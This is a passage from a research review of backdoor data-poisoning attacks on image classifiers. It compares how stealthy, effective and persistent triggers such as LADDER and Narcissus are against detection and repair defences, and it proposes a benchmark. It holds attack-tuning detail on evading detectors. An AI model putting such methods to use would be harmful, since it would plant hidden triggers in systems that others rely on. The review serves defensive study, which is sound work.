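O₁ is the substitute's loss on clean and poisoned images, so it covers both ASR and clean accuracy. O₂ is the size of the trigger. O₃ is low when the trigger uses only the lowest frequencies, which blurring and compression tend to preserve. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of triggers, varies them, and favours those that no other trigger beats on all three objectives. Among these, it favours triggers close to the attacker's desired values, because the set also includes useless extremes, such as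 an invisible trigger that never works.

On CIFAR-10, most of the triggers LADDER found had a size below 0.4 and an ASR above 99%, a combination the weighted sum had not achieved. Across five datasets, with 5% of the data poisoned, the ASR was between 99.5% and 99.99%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.23 points on average. The CIFAR-10 trigger had a size of 0.32, compared with the 0.53 that Tajalli and colleagues measured for BppAttack. The two studies give similar values for BadNets (2.7 and 2.8), so LADDER might well have ranked first for stealth in the input in their comparison.

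Liu and colleagues also varied the strength of one trigger while holding everything else fixed, which the three-space study did not do. The trigger was random low-frequency noise, tested on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18. The last column averages the ASR after blurring, brightening and compressing the images.

| Size of the noise trigger | ASR | ASR after image processing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.1% | 81.5% |
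| 0.5 | 95.9% | 91.7% |
| 1.0 | 99.0% | 96.9% |

With this noise trigger, a higher ASR requires a more visible change. The optimised trigger reached 99.99% at a size of 0.32, more than the noise achieved at three times that size, so the tradeoff in the table is largely specific to the noise. Optimisation helped less with image processing, where the optimised trigger averaged 90.2% in the main test and 82.5% in another, about what the noise achieves at sizes between 0.25 and 0.5.

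LADDER only approximates the frontier. When Liu and colleagues dropped O₃ and searched only for a small, effective trigger, they got a size of 0.40 at an ASR of 99.99%. The search with all three objectives found a trigger of size 0.32 at the same ASR, and that trigger was also available to the simpler search.

In LADDER, "robustness" means that the backdoor survives changes to the image. None of the three objectives covers repairing the model or detecting the backdoor inside it. Liu and colleagues tested some defences afterwards, and Neural Cleanse flagged none of the five models. Fine-pruning destroyed clean accuracy before it removed the backdoor. Three defences that intervene in training worked much better on CIFAR-10, lowering the ASR to 25.0% (ASD), 5.2% (CBD) and 0.0% (DBD), with clean accuracy between 86.6% and 92.4%.

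Liu and colleagues treat these results as a natural limit of an attacker who has no access to the model. But the victim of a data-poisoning attack trains the model, so a defender who controls training is the one LADDER should be expected to face. They also suggest that DBD erased the backdoor because the trigger was so weak. DBD cut the success rate of BadNets to 1.0% as well, though, and the BadNets trigger is more than eight times as large. DBD's success therefore doesn't show that fainter triggers make less persistent backdoors.

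### Detection and repair in the same study

Abad and colleagues come closest to testing the same attacks against both detection and repair. Besides their main tests, they trained ten backdoored models for each set-up and ran three detectors on them, Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN. The detectors tended to find successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors, but they missed successful Narcissus backdoors.

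Narcissus was also the hardest of the five attacks to remove on CIFAR-100. The defences AIBD and Metasift lowered its ASR only by reducing clean accuracy to single digits. Trap and Replace, which acts during training, did better, with an ASR of about 22% at a clean accuracy of about 53%. Other tests count against Narcissus, although it seems to meet all three goals on this evidence alone. FT-SAM largely removed it on CIFAR-10, its input footprint is the largest in the three-space study, and Tajalli and colleagues measured an ASR of only 70.9% for it on CIFAR-100. The five attacks did not include Grond or Adap-Patch.

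### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive test would measure everything on the same backdoored models. For each setting s of an attack, let w_s be the backdoored model, w₀ a clean model trained in the same way and R the repair. Three numbers describe the result:

$$A(s)=\mathrm{acc}(w_0)-\mathrm{acc}(w_s)$$

$$D(s)=\Pr[\text{the defender flags } w_s]$$

$$P(s)=\mathrm{ASR}(R(w_s))-\mathrm{ASR}(R(w_0))$$

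The attacker wants low accuracy loss (A), a low detection rate (D) and high persistence (P). P is calculated by subtracting the attack success rate (ASR) of a clean model, as in the stricter measure of persistence in the section on fine-tuning.

The experimenters would have to decide in advance what the defender can access. One version of the test could give the defender the model's weights and a clean 1% of the training data, and another could provide the whole poisoned training set. Mixing the two would repeat the confusion over LADDER, which does well against a buyer of finished models but badly against a company that trains its own.

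The test should also be fair to defenders. They can't tune a repair on the hidden trigger, so they should tune each one on models with other backdoors, subject to a limit such as one point of lost clean accuracy. They should know how the attack works, but not the trigger. Against Grond, they would then flag unusually low UCLC values as well as high ones, and against the Sparse Backdoor, they would look for a dominant direction in the weights. The attacker should then be allowed to respond to these defenses.

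Experimenters should fine-tune every layer on both the original task and a new one until the attack success rate stops changing. Afterwards, they should search for altered triggers and measure how quickly the backdoor returns. They should also distil each model into a fresh network.

Each attack would need to be tested at many settings. The experimenters could vary Grond's trigger strength, suppression and poisoning rate separately, then search over all of them together as LADDER does, with D and P among the objectives. If persistence consistently fell whenever detection was reduced, across many such searches on different attacks, that would be good evidence of a real tradeoff against those defenders.

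A common test would need more backdoored and clean models than is usual. If a detector flags 5 of 20 backdoored models, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. To show that its false-alarm rate is below 5%, it would have to check about 60 clean models without flagging any. The limit on false alarms must also apply to all detectors combined, because ten independent detectors, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would together flag 40% of clean models.

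Testing four attacks at six settings, with 20 training runs per setting on each of two datasets, would require 960 backdoored models. Adding 60 clean models per dataset and running ten defences on every model would bring the total to 10,800 runs. Abad and colleagues needed more than 170 days of computing for 2,798 runs. At the same average time per run, this test would take about 660 days on one machine, not counting any tuning or long fine-tuning.
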